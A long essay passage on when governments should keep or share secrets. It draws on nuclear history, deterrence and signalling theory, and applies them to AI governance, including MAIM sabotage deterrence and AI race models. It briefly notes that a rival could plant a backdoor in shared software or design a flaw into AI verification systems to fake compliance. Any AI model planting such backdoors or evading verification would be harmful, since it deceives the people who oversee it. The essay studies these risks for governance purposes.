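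A country with thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, risks much less by publishing its total than a country with few. An enemy that knew the number would still have no hope of destroying them all. So when a strong state proposes equal transparency, a weak state sees a request to give up secrecy that the strong state does not need.

Chinese scholars have made this argument about their own country. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, has explained how ambiguity about how many weapons it has helps a small force survive. Wu Riqiang went further in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), arguing that China had relied on an attacker never being certain that it couldn't strike back, rather than on its own certainty that it could.

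Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its diplomats have also long argued that such statements of intent matter more than the number of warheads a country has. They want the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans came down to China's level. This was in effect a refusal, because the United States had several thousand warheads at the time and China probably had a few hundred.

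The usual reply is that when a country keeps its strategy secret, other countries assume the worst. In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's network of military tunnels and suggested that it might hide as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists thought the true number was around a tenth of that and attacked the team's methods, but they could not settle the matter without an official figure. Iraq did not convincingly account for weapons it no longer possessed, and this failure helped bring about the invasion of 2003.

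In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. China did not say how many would hold missiles. Trachtenberg argues that China has abandoned its policy of keeping only a small deterrent, and quotes the head of American nuclear forces, who called the expansion "breathtaking". Secrecy failed to hide the silos and still left outsiders guessing about their purpose, which is arguably the worst combination for China.

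Opacity makes sense for a weak state if it fears a surprise attack more than an arms race, because uncertainty helps protect it from attack but may encourage its rival to build more weapons. China's argument for opacity was strongest when its missiles were few and easy to hit. As its arsenal grows and more of it moves around on trucks and submarines, China has less need to hide the total and more reason to worry about how others will react.

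A government with fewer AI chips than its rival might likewise refuse inspection, even if it did not intend to break a limit on training. An honest count of its chips would reveal how far behind it was, and perhaps which data centres an enemy should sabotage.

### Working with a rival on AI safety

Joint research on AI safety can reveal a lot, even if it sounds less risky than an exchange of military secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways such research could go wrong.

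Joint work might speed up AI everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Training chatbots on human feedback, for example, makes them both better behaved and more useful. Cooperation might also help a lagging rival catch up. It might expose secrets that have little to do with AI, since two countries cannot study how an AI cyberattack would damage one country's networks without discussing how those networks are built. A partner might also use its access to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

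On these grounds, Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas, verification research and the writing of shared protocols, easier to share than the others. Verification research develops technical ways to check claims about AI systems. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does little to make the next model more capable. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know, although countries sometimes try to bend international standards in their favour.

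They found more danger in joint testing of models. To learn the worst a model can do, testers use techniques that bring out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are safer to share. Shared infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train an AI weapon.

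Even verification research is risky, because a partner could design a flaw into the checking system and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws, so in this case openness would reduce the risk. Their ranking is based on judgement, not experiments. It also leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so the areas where sharing is likely to be least risky may not be the ones where it is most needed.

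Some defenders of secrecy could also appeal to a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams race to build powerful AI and each chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, but a disaster for everyone becomes more likely the less careful the winner has been. The risk was higher when the teams knew how capable their competitors were. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has more reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing about the others.

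*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what atomic spying might teach the AI field, uses this model to argue that espionage makes AI races more dangerous. One commenter objected that a leader without information about its rivals cannot know it is ahead, so it may assume they are at least level and spend as little as it can on safety. The objection is a good one, because real governments start out suspicious of each other. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a team that is far behind takes greater risks under some conditions than one that is close, so hiding a large lead might be safer than revealing it.

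### Atomic secrets and Soviet spies

These arguments all assume that a government can keep its secrets from the rival that matters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, famously failed to do so. Its director, General Leslie Groves, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut it off, or investigate its leaders after the war. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator examining war spending, asked about one of the project's sites, and the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received a full account only after he became president in April 1945, when Soviet intelligence had already been following the work for years.

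*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on research by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who concludes that the Manhattan Project's security kept its secret from Germany and its partners, and largely from American politicians and the public. It did not keep the secret from the Soviet Union. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave Soviet scientists some confidence that it was not an American trick. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

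Secrecy may still have given the United States some time. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, reports estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so the spies may have saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spying saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he agrees that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Even a short delay could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he then had a bomb that might keep the Americans out.

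Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government also made some of its knowledge public in the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. Groves approved the report, partly to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss. He thought the valuable secrets were the most technical ones. His critics replied that even a general outline would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist and a textbook, so defenders of secrecy can fairly cite it as a case in which informing the public also helped a rival.

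The damage at home is harder to measure. Legislators could not question a programme they had never heard of, and the secrecy continued after the war that had justified it. Wellerstein warns scientists in other fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". This supports Kantrowitz's fear that emergency measures become habits.

Secrecy even protected one of the spies. Decoded Soviet messages had identified Ted Hall, a young physicist who gave away the bomb design, but he did not confess when questioned. To prosecute him, the government would have had to reveal that it was reading Soviet codes, so it let him go. The public did not learn what he had done until 1995.

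The essay on atomic espionage points out that spies can easily pass on a simple design but can hardly pass on a researcher's feel for which problems are worth pursuing. If AI progress depends mainly on enormous numbers of chips, a stolen idea may help a rival less than the plutonium design helped the Soviet Union. A fallback position, though, is about as easy to pass on as a secret can be, and Japan's fit into one telegram. A government negotiating limits on AI would have good reason to keep its own fallback secret, but it would probably need to settle it, as Hughes did, among a few people who had no need to write to each other.

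## The view that rivals should be told

A threat has no value until a rival knows about it, unlike a fallback position, which loses its value once the rival learns it. A government that secretly decides to retaliate against some act may end up having to do so, when a warning might have prevented the act. People who study deterrence therefore regard some disclosures to an enemy as the purpose of a policy rather than as leaks.

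Promises depend on disclosure too. Thomas Schelling, one of the strategists behind the American theory of arms control, stressed that a threat needs to come with a promise not to punish the other side if it complies. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to comply.

Schelling also saw that a state may have to give up some of its freedom to be believed. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to assume it will fight. This works only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

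Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) makes the same point through comedy. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but has not told anyone. A rogue American general then orders an attack. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains that the whole point of the machine "is lost" if its owners keep it secret. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) observe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

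The Soviet Union later built a less drastic version. Its Perimetr system could pass on the order for a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study by a former Pentagon planner, criticises Moscow for keeping the system secret for some time, since a hidden weapon cannot deter. One possible defence is that Perimetr was meant to steady Soviet leaders, which did not require anyone else to know about it. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to check whether a warning was a false alarm.

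### When armed forces reveal what they have

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns of them, but some don't, and Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. Suppose the United States could disable North Korean missiles before launch through a flaw in their electronics. If it keeps this ability secret, the ability deters nobody. If it only claims to have the ability, North Korea may not believe it. If it demonstrates the ability, North Korea will look for the flaw and repair it.

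Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes have good reason to reveal clandestine capabilities, because they can gain a lot from looking powerful and may never have to fight. Many scholars had concluded that states should almost never do so. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability when it both has, or can build, another way of doing the same job and expects the rival to be slow or inept at finding a countermeasure.

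In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic from the Soviet air defence forces. The release showed that Moscow was lying about the incident, but also that the United States could listen to those conversations. Green and Long think the United States had little to lose, because the interception was useful but not unique. New codes and procedures would have cost the Soviet Union a lot, and its air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. The United States released intelligence again, on a larger scale, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

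Secrecy made more sense for CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The United States had no substitute for it, and Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. Secrecy also made sense in the 1960s, when the US Navy hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring eventually told the Soviet Union, which found ways to counter the tracking, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

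These cases fit the theory well, but they are not a fair sample. Public knowledge of CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence, and the best-kept secrets are missing from the record. If some of those secrets involve capabilities that a state could safely have revealed, the theory would look weaker.

Both of Green and Long's conditions are about countermeasures, but a rival might instead copy what it sees, and so might countries the state did not consider when it decided to disclose. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in an exchange with Green and Long, *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). The theory partly answers the objection, since a capability that others are about to copy will not stay unique for long, so its owner gives up less by revealing it. That answer is weaker if others learn from the disclosure what is worth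 copying. In AI, a competitor that learns a method works might avoid months of failed experiments.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) suggests that a navy could show that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance but withhold the technical details. The navy would then impress its rivals and still have an advantage in a war. Holmes admits that the hard part is judging how much to reveal.

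A government could use the same approach to explain a limit on AI. It could tell a rival that its own model had found a way into a power company's network, without describing the method. That would make the danger clear, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

### Disclosures that make a rival spend money

Mahnken is more interested in wearing a rival down than in calming it. The Soviet Union was determined to defend its airspace and spent about 15 percent of its military budget on air defence, nearly as much as on its navy. American strategists therefore had reason to think a new bomber would draw Soviet money away from weapons that could threaten the United States.

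The B-1 bomber was suited to this because the United States developed it in the open. Soviet planners could see that they would need new radars, interceptors and missiles to stop an aircraft that flew fast and very low. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, after four prototypes, but President Reagan revived it in 1981 and the Air Force bought 100.

Research on stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, was public at first and later became secret. *Aviation Week* reported on it in June 1975. The F-117 attack aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until 10 November 1988. It displayed the larger B-2 bomber 12 days later. Secrecy had added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2.

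According to Mahnken, the Soviet Union responded to the F-117 by raising its air defence budget by 8 percent a year. The spending apparently did not produce an effective defence. In 1985 American intelligence judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering them. The United States reportedly fed false technical information to Soviet spies, which may have hindered Soviet efforts. But the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence since 1945, so it is hard to say how much of the budget increase was due to stealth.

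The disclosures were also probably not part of a plan, and their timing had more to do with American elections than with sending the Soviets a strategic message. Defense Secretary Harold Brown revealed stealth technology in August 1980, in the middle of an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of the B-1's cancellation. The announcement shocked the people who ran the programme. The Reagan administration had accused Carter's of playing politics, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

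The Homing Overlay Experiment was a more deliberate attempt to mislead. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the United States tried to hit a dummy warhead with an interceptor. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had scored a hit, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. For the fourth test they left out the explosives and made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

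The Pentagon ended the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged the American reputation for superior technology. In 1993 *The New York Times* reported that the scheme had fooled both Congress and the Kremlin. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders took Reagan's plans for missile defence as "a real threat". That shows they were worried about the programme, but it is weaker evidence that the tests had worried them.

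*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2021) lists five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly the rival could counter it, how cheaply the rival could do so, and how soon one's own side could take the next step. By these tests, codebreaking should stay secret because a rival can change its codes quickly. Mahnken also suggests hinting at breakthroughs that may not exist.

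Advice like this is dangerous for anyone trying to build a norm. Hinting at a secret breakthrough would encourage a rival to spend more on AI, which a government that wants limits on AI does not want. And if that government has staged a demonstration once, its rival has good reason to suspect its next honest warning.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because success might let the rival overcome that power's nuclear deterrent. The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

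The proposal requires rivals to tell each other a lot. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want states to discuss their red lines, explain which steps they would take before a serious attack, and let each other verify what happens in their data centres. The main red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

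Critics doubt that such a red line would be clear enough. In a review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that automation happens gradually. A country could add chips and hand over a little more research to its AI systems each month, and no single month's change would seem to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits over time, since a rival would learn from a small act of sabotage that it had gone too far. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to be a red line.

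The power grid is only a partial answer to Delaney's problem. Everyone would notice a blackout across the United States, whereas a rival might have to guess how much of a laboratory's research still involved people. We also do not know that the threat has protected the grid, because rivals may have had no strong wish to attack it.

Another objection is that the threat is too weak. A country loses its project whether it stops for fear of sabotage or carries on and is attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. It might also choose safer methods if rivals made clear that they would attack only the riskiest ones. This seems right, but it means that MAIM would only slow a determined state.

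Green and Long's problem arises again with threats of sabotage. A cyberattack on a data centre depends on a flaw that the owner has not found, so a state that demonstrates the attack will probably lose the use of it. A state can threaten a missile strike openly, because a missile works just as well if the owner knows about it, but a missile strike is more likely than a cyberattack to start a war.

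This problem would get worse if AI companies improved their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore want data centres to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor projects and interfere with them without bombing. That is hard to reconcile with a company's need to protect its models from theft.

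Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that a threat works only if several uncertain steps all happen.

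### Promising not to dominate

A leading state might instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more optimistic, though only under some conditions.

They are concerned about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over any rival indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily give the United States such an advantage. But if China or Russia expected it to, and thought the United States would use that advantage to end their independence, they might start a war while they still could.

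Patell and Guest model this as a game. The leader knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose the rival would lose 30 points from a war now and 100 from domination later. It does best to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If the rival's estimate starts at 40 percent, the leader can prevent the war by lowering it to 25 percent, without winning the rival's complete trust.

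The leader could try to do this with a costly signal. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a promise that would be costly to break, for example because voters or allies would punish the leader.
- A sunk cost is one that the leader pays at once, whatever it does later.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, again whatever the leader does.
- A reducible cost works like a deposit, which the leader gets back if it keeps its word.

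Sunk costs often help a state show that it is willing to fight, but they do little to show restraint. Suppose an aggressive leader expects to gain 80 points from domination. That leader will spend 20 points on looking peaceful, since this still leaves a gain of 60. A restrained leader would spend the same amount to avoid a war, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

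Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 20 points, the aggressive leader would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. With a penalty of 80 or more, it would gain nothing by breaking the promise. The rival still could not tell which kind of leader it was facing, but this would no longer matter because both kinds would behave the same way.

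A penalty of that size is hard to arrange. A country with overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which penalties that look large today could look trivial after AI has transformed the economy. Another problem, type shift, is that a restrained government may lose the next election or change its mind once domination is within reach.

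A deposit avoids some of these difficulties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and an aggressive United States might take it back by force.

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination very difficult or impossible for the leader. Its AI systems might lack the abilities needed to overpower other countries or refuse to use them. Its weapons might fire only after an enemy attacked. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. A rival would also need proof that the systems it knew about had these limits and that the leader was hiding no others, so the leader would have to open much of its AI industry to inspection.

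Some reassurances might even alarm rivals. If the Pentagon announced special rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the likely benefit outweighs this risk, because new rules are weak evidence that a decisive weapon is coming.

Patell and Guest leave open a more basic worry that the ability to make binding commitments may help adversaries coerce the United States. A robber gains little by threatening a bank clerk who cannot open the safe, and a government that cannot bind itself is similarly protected. Once it can make reliable promises about AI, rivals can demand promises it would rather not make. Patell and Guest suggest looking for mechanisms that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. A rule that AI must not help overthrow foreign governments might qualify, but a large deposit of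 chips would not, since the two sides could attach any condition to it.

### Does knowing a rival's progress calm a race?

Openness about threats and promises is different from openness about progress. Defenders of secrecy about progress can cite Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, but the model can also support openness, depending on how large the lead is.

In a version with two teams, each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care, both between 0 and 1. The team with the higher skill minus care wins the race. The winner's care is the chance that its AI is safe, so a winner with care of 0.8 causes a disaster 20 percent of the time. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

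Suppose both teams know each other's skill. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must cut its care below the leader's by at least the gap in skill. This is worth doing only if it prefers a riskier victory of its own to a safer victory by the leader. The leader can therefore hold its position as long as its care is no greater than the gap divided by *e*, so a larger gap lets it be more careful.

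If each team knows only its own skill, its best choice is to set its care at its skill divided by 1 plus *e*. With *e* at 0.5, a leader with a skill of 0.8 would choose care of about 0.53, and the risk of disaster would be 47 percent. The leader would make the same choice whether its rival was close or far behind, because it would not know its rival's skill.

If the leader and its rival now learn each other's skill, the race can become much more dangerous or much safer, depending on the rival's skill. If the rival's skill is 0.7, the gap is only 0.1, so the leader cuts its care to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 47 to 80 percent. If the rival's skill is 0.4, the leader raises its care to 0.8 and the risk falls from 47 to 20 percent.

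Whether mutual knowledge raises or lowers the average risk depends on the assumptions. With these numbers, if every level of skill between 0 and 1 is equally likely, mutual knowledge lowers the average risk from about 56 to 42 percent. If skill can range from 0 to 2, so that it matters more relative to cutting corners, mutual knowledge raises the average risk from about 19 to 23 percent. If skill ranges from 0 to 1 and *e* is 1, mutual knowledge makes no difference on average.

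Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger was lowest when teams knew neither their own skill nor their rivals'. But a government deciding what to tell a rival usually has some idea of its own strength, so the result offers it little guidance.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager built a more general model, in which the leading team is more likely, but not certain, to win. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also found the two opposing effects of information, with teams taking more care when they discover that they are far apart and less when they discover that they are close.

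These models assume that the information is true, but a state may lie about its progress. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union flew its few new bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Americans began to fear a "bomber gap", and the United States, which was already stronger, built more bombers in response.

Revealing a large lead does not always calm a rival either. In 1961 the Kennedy administration let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, know that it had seen through his boasts about missiles and that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think this contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year. That would fit Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's finding that a team far behind may gamble.

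Bostrom's point about safety measures that take longer than the lead also applies here. Learning of a six-month lead could make the leader more careful if the necessary precautions take one month. If they take a year, the news could instead encourage the rival by showing that it could still win.

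## The view that each audience should be told only what it needs

Some people think governments can avoid most of the conflict between openness and secrecy, because different audiences need different information. A government that wants to limit AI training can publish its aims, the rule it proposes and its reasons. It can show evidence of cheating to close allies, or to a body that many states trust. It can keep secret from almost everyone how it got the evidence and what terms it would settle for.

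If an American satellite spots an undeclared data centre, this view holds that Washington should publicly defend the rule against secret training, give the site's coordinates to an inspectorate, and not reveal how sharp its satellite images are. Undecided states would then know enough to judge the rule and inspectors enough to visit the site, while the builders would learn little about how to hide the next one.

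Wilson's letter to the Senate divided diplomacy into public treaties and private negotiations. This view adds a third category, information that some outsiders receive and others do not. But a speaker who chooses what each audience hears can also tell each one a different story, so sensible listeners need some reason to believe what they hear.

### One speaker, an ally and a rival

The economists Farrell and Gibbons worked out in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) when listeners should believe a speaker who can address them together or separately. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. Speaking does not in itself help or hurt the speaker, nobody can check the claim, and the speaker has no reputation to protect. A listener therefore believes the speaker only if the speaker would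 not gain by lying in either situation.

Suppose a government knows whether a new way of training AI is dangerous or safe. An ally and a rival would each ban the method if they knew it was dangerous and use it if they knew it was safe. The government wants its ally to choose correctly. It also wants its rival to avoid a dangerous method, since an accident there could hurt everyone. But if the method is safe, the government would like the rival to ban it by mistake.

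The numbers below are invented. They show how much better off the government is when a listener believes the truth than when the listener believes the opposite.

| | Method is dangerous | Method is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ally believes the truth | +4 | +3 |
| Rival believes the truth (mild rivalry) | +2 | −1 |
| Rival believes the truth (intense rivalry) | +2 | −5 |
| Both believe the truth (mild rivalry) | +6 | +2 |
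| Both believe the truth (intense rivalry) | +6 | −2 |

The ally can trust a private briefing, because the government gains from being honest with it whether the method is dangerous or safe. The rival would learn nothing from one, because the government would tell it that the method was dangerous even if it was safe.

If the rivalry is mild, speaking in public solves the problem. A government that called a safe method dangerous would gain 1 by fooling its rival but lose 3 by misleading its ally, so it does better to be honest. The rival can work this out, so it believes a message that it would have ignored if the ally weren't also listening.

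If the rivalry is intense, fooling the rival is worth 5 to the government, more than the 3 it loses by misleading its ally. The ally and the rival then both expect the government to publicly call any new method dangerous, so neither believes the warning. The government can still inform its ally, but only in private. So a public warning about AI, even a true one, may be least believable when the rivalry is most intense.

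Sometimes a speaker can persuade two audiences together but neither one separately. An AI company might want investors to think that its next model will be very powerful and regulators to think that it will be modest, so each group has reason to doubt what it hears in private. If the company has to make one statement to both, a distortion that helps it with one group hurts it with the other, so it may have no incentive to mislead either. This is a good argument against telling each audience only what it needs, because separate briefings make the company hard to believe.

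Farrell and Gibbons apply the opposite case to treaty negotiations. If negotiators had to make every statement in public, they might speak to please voters at home, leaving "only vacuous posturing". A diplomat who would admit a weakness to a foreign counterpart in private may have to deny it on television.

A speaker may also prefer to tell nobody. In another of the paper's examples, a government plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods. Residents of both may keep investing in their homes as long as they think the road will probably go elsewhere, so the government gains by saying nothing. For the same reason, a great power that could defend only one of two allies might keep both hoping for its protection. So an ally should not assume that a silent partner has no information to share.

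The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the ally's payoff doesn't depend on what the rival does, but a real ally might accept a limit on AI only if the rival did too. It also has only two possible situations, which means that a speaker whom both listeners would believe in private is always believable in public. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) added a third type of speaker and found cases in which private talk worked but public talk did not. The basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found in the laboratory that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first.

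### Giving the evidence to an international body

A government that has spotted a secret data centre can offer pictures as evidence. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020), who developed the idea of the disclosure dilemma, argue that international organisations can help the government use this evidence. They think these organisations are sometimes more useful for keeping information secret than for spreading it, which is what most scholars had valued them for.

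A government gives its evidence to an organisation, which stores it securely and lets only a few people see it. The organisation's experts check the evidence against other sources, then the organisation publishes its conclusions without the details that would expose the source. If it has inspectors, it can use the evidence as a tip, send them to the site and publish what they find, so it never has to release the original evidence.

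A government could instead remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. Carnegie and Carson object that a court or inspectorate often needs the details the government has removed. They add that the government usually wants a particular result, so its claim looks like a bare assertion without those details.

Telling only close allies has a different weakness, because the support of other governments may also be needed. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A coalition to limit AI would have the same problem if it needed support from dozens of governments but trusted only a few with its secrets.

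The wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s showed that publishing intelligence can help an adversary, and that sharing it confidentially can reduce that risk. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders sent people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The United States helped set up a war crimes tribunal but was reluctant to give it intelligence. As Carnegie and Carson describe, the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, held more hearings in private, and used intelligence to find other evidence. American officials then shared more, which helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia.

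These arrangements are common. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the 106 international organisations they sampled had a procedure for handling confidential information. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its inspectorate to protect military and civil secrets, and the International Monetary Fund sorts sensitive banking documents into three levels.

### Did secrecy bring out more evidence?

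The IAEA offers a test of this view because it changed its rules. For decades it mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from some members about others, and it became better at protecting that intelligence.

In the book's chapter "Nuclear Proliferation," Carnegie and Carson (2020) compared the years before and after this change. They collected data on intelligence given to the agency and examined every country they classed as a nuclear proliferation case, from Algeria to Taiwan. They concluded that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

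The finding about sharing is the more convincing of the two, because a government that fears leaks has an obvious reason to share more when the risk falls. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to explain. Of the 14 countries with case studies, eight have histories that end in 1991 or earlier, so only six provide evidence of what happened under the new system. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes around the time the Cold War ended and their own governments changed. Carnegie and Carson consider other explanations, but with so few countries it is hard to separate the effect of confidentiality from everything else that changed around 1991.

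Confidential evidence can persuade other governments without becoming public, but it may not be enough to make a country accept inspections. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, showed his board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board backed his request to inspect them. North Korea did not open the sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

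Governments can also ignore an available secure channel. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. The United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April, too late for inspectors to see the site intact. Israel wanted the building destroyed, and it might have lost the element of surprise by telling the agency first.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a test case with more data. When one country accuses another of unfairly subsidising an industry, the best evidence is often a company's costs, prices and contracts, which its competitors want to see. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft makers, and Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its defence. A long dispute over Boeing and Airbus was a turning point in the WTO's rules for protecting business secrets.

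Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, measured how much sensitive information governments submitted before and after the reforms, partly by studying redactions in dispute documents. They also compared trade across industries. Governments submitted more of this information after the reforms, and trade grew in the industries where it mattered most.

Redactions are an imperfect measure, because a government might black out more of its documents once the rules make it easier, without submitting anything new. The trade results help address this doubt, since extra redactions alone would not increase trade. But the industries with the most secrets, such as aircraft, also differ from others in many ways that affect trade.

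Carnegie and Carson also studied a centre for settling disputes between foreign investors and governments, which, by contrast, became more open. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, the book shows that such openness can make it harder for an organisation to uphold its rules. The reviewer admired the book but wanted to know how confidentiality systems differ, what they cost to build, and whether some suit certain organisations better than others. Anyone designing an AI inspectorate would need those answers, because they could not work out how many staff should see a company's files from a result that averages over good and bad systems.

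### Can citizens agree to a secret?

Confidential evidence may make rules easier to enforce, but it leaves citizens unable to check part of what their government does in their name. The political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens need information to hold their government to account, but some policies they would support would fail if everyone knew the details.

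Thompson answered that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it has been debated in public. Citizens can discuss whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked. A government can also publish the general policy while hiding the details, or publish everything once the danger has passed.

Thompson asked for an actual debate, which is more demanding than asking whether people would agree if they knew. Immanuel Kant had proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this test is hypothetical and leaves room for actual secrecy. It is easier for an official to imagine that the public would approve than to ask openly in a legislature.

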